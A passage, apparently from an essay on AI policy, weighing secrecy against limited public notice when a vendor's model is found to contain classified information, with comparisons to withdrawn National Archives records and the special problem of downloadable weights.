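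But secrecy keeps the discovery from people who need to act on it. A customer that fine-tuned the contaminated model, or a developer that trained a new model on its answers, would keep using and copying the secret without knowing it. Secrecy also makes it easier to do nothing, as with the files left on a commercial cloud for two years. And it hides the government's mistakes. In a sample of 1,353 records withdrawn from the National Archives, the auditors found that 24 per cent clearly should no longer have been classified.

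After the audit, the agencies agreed to tell the public when they withdrew records and how many, without describing the contents. A vendor could similarly tell everyone who held the weights or was allowed to train on the model's answers to delete a particular version and anything built from it. The notice could give the version number and dates but not the subject. If the vendor regularly sent such notices for other reasons, such as privacy or copyright, one more would attract little attention. The government could separately give Congress a count of contaminated models, as the Department of Energy does with pages of Restricted Data.

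If only the vendor and its partners serve the model, a limited notice like this seems the better choice once they have cut off access. The choice is harder when the weights are downloadable, because the vendor doesn't know who has copies and can reach those people only through a public notice. After such a notice, careful developers would delete the model, but anyone looking for secrets would keep it and know which version to search.
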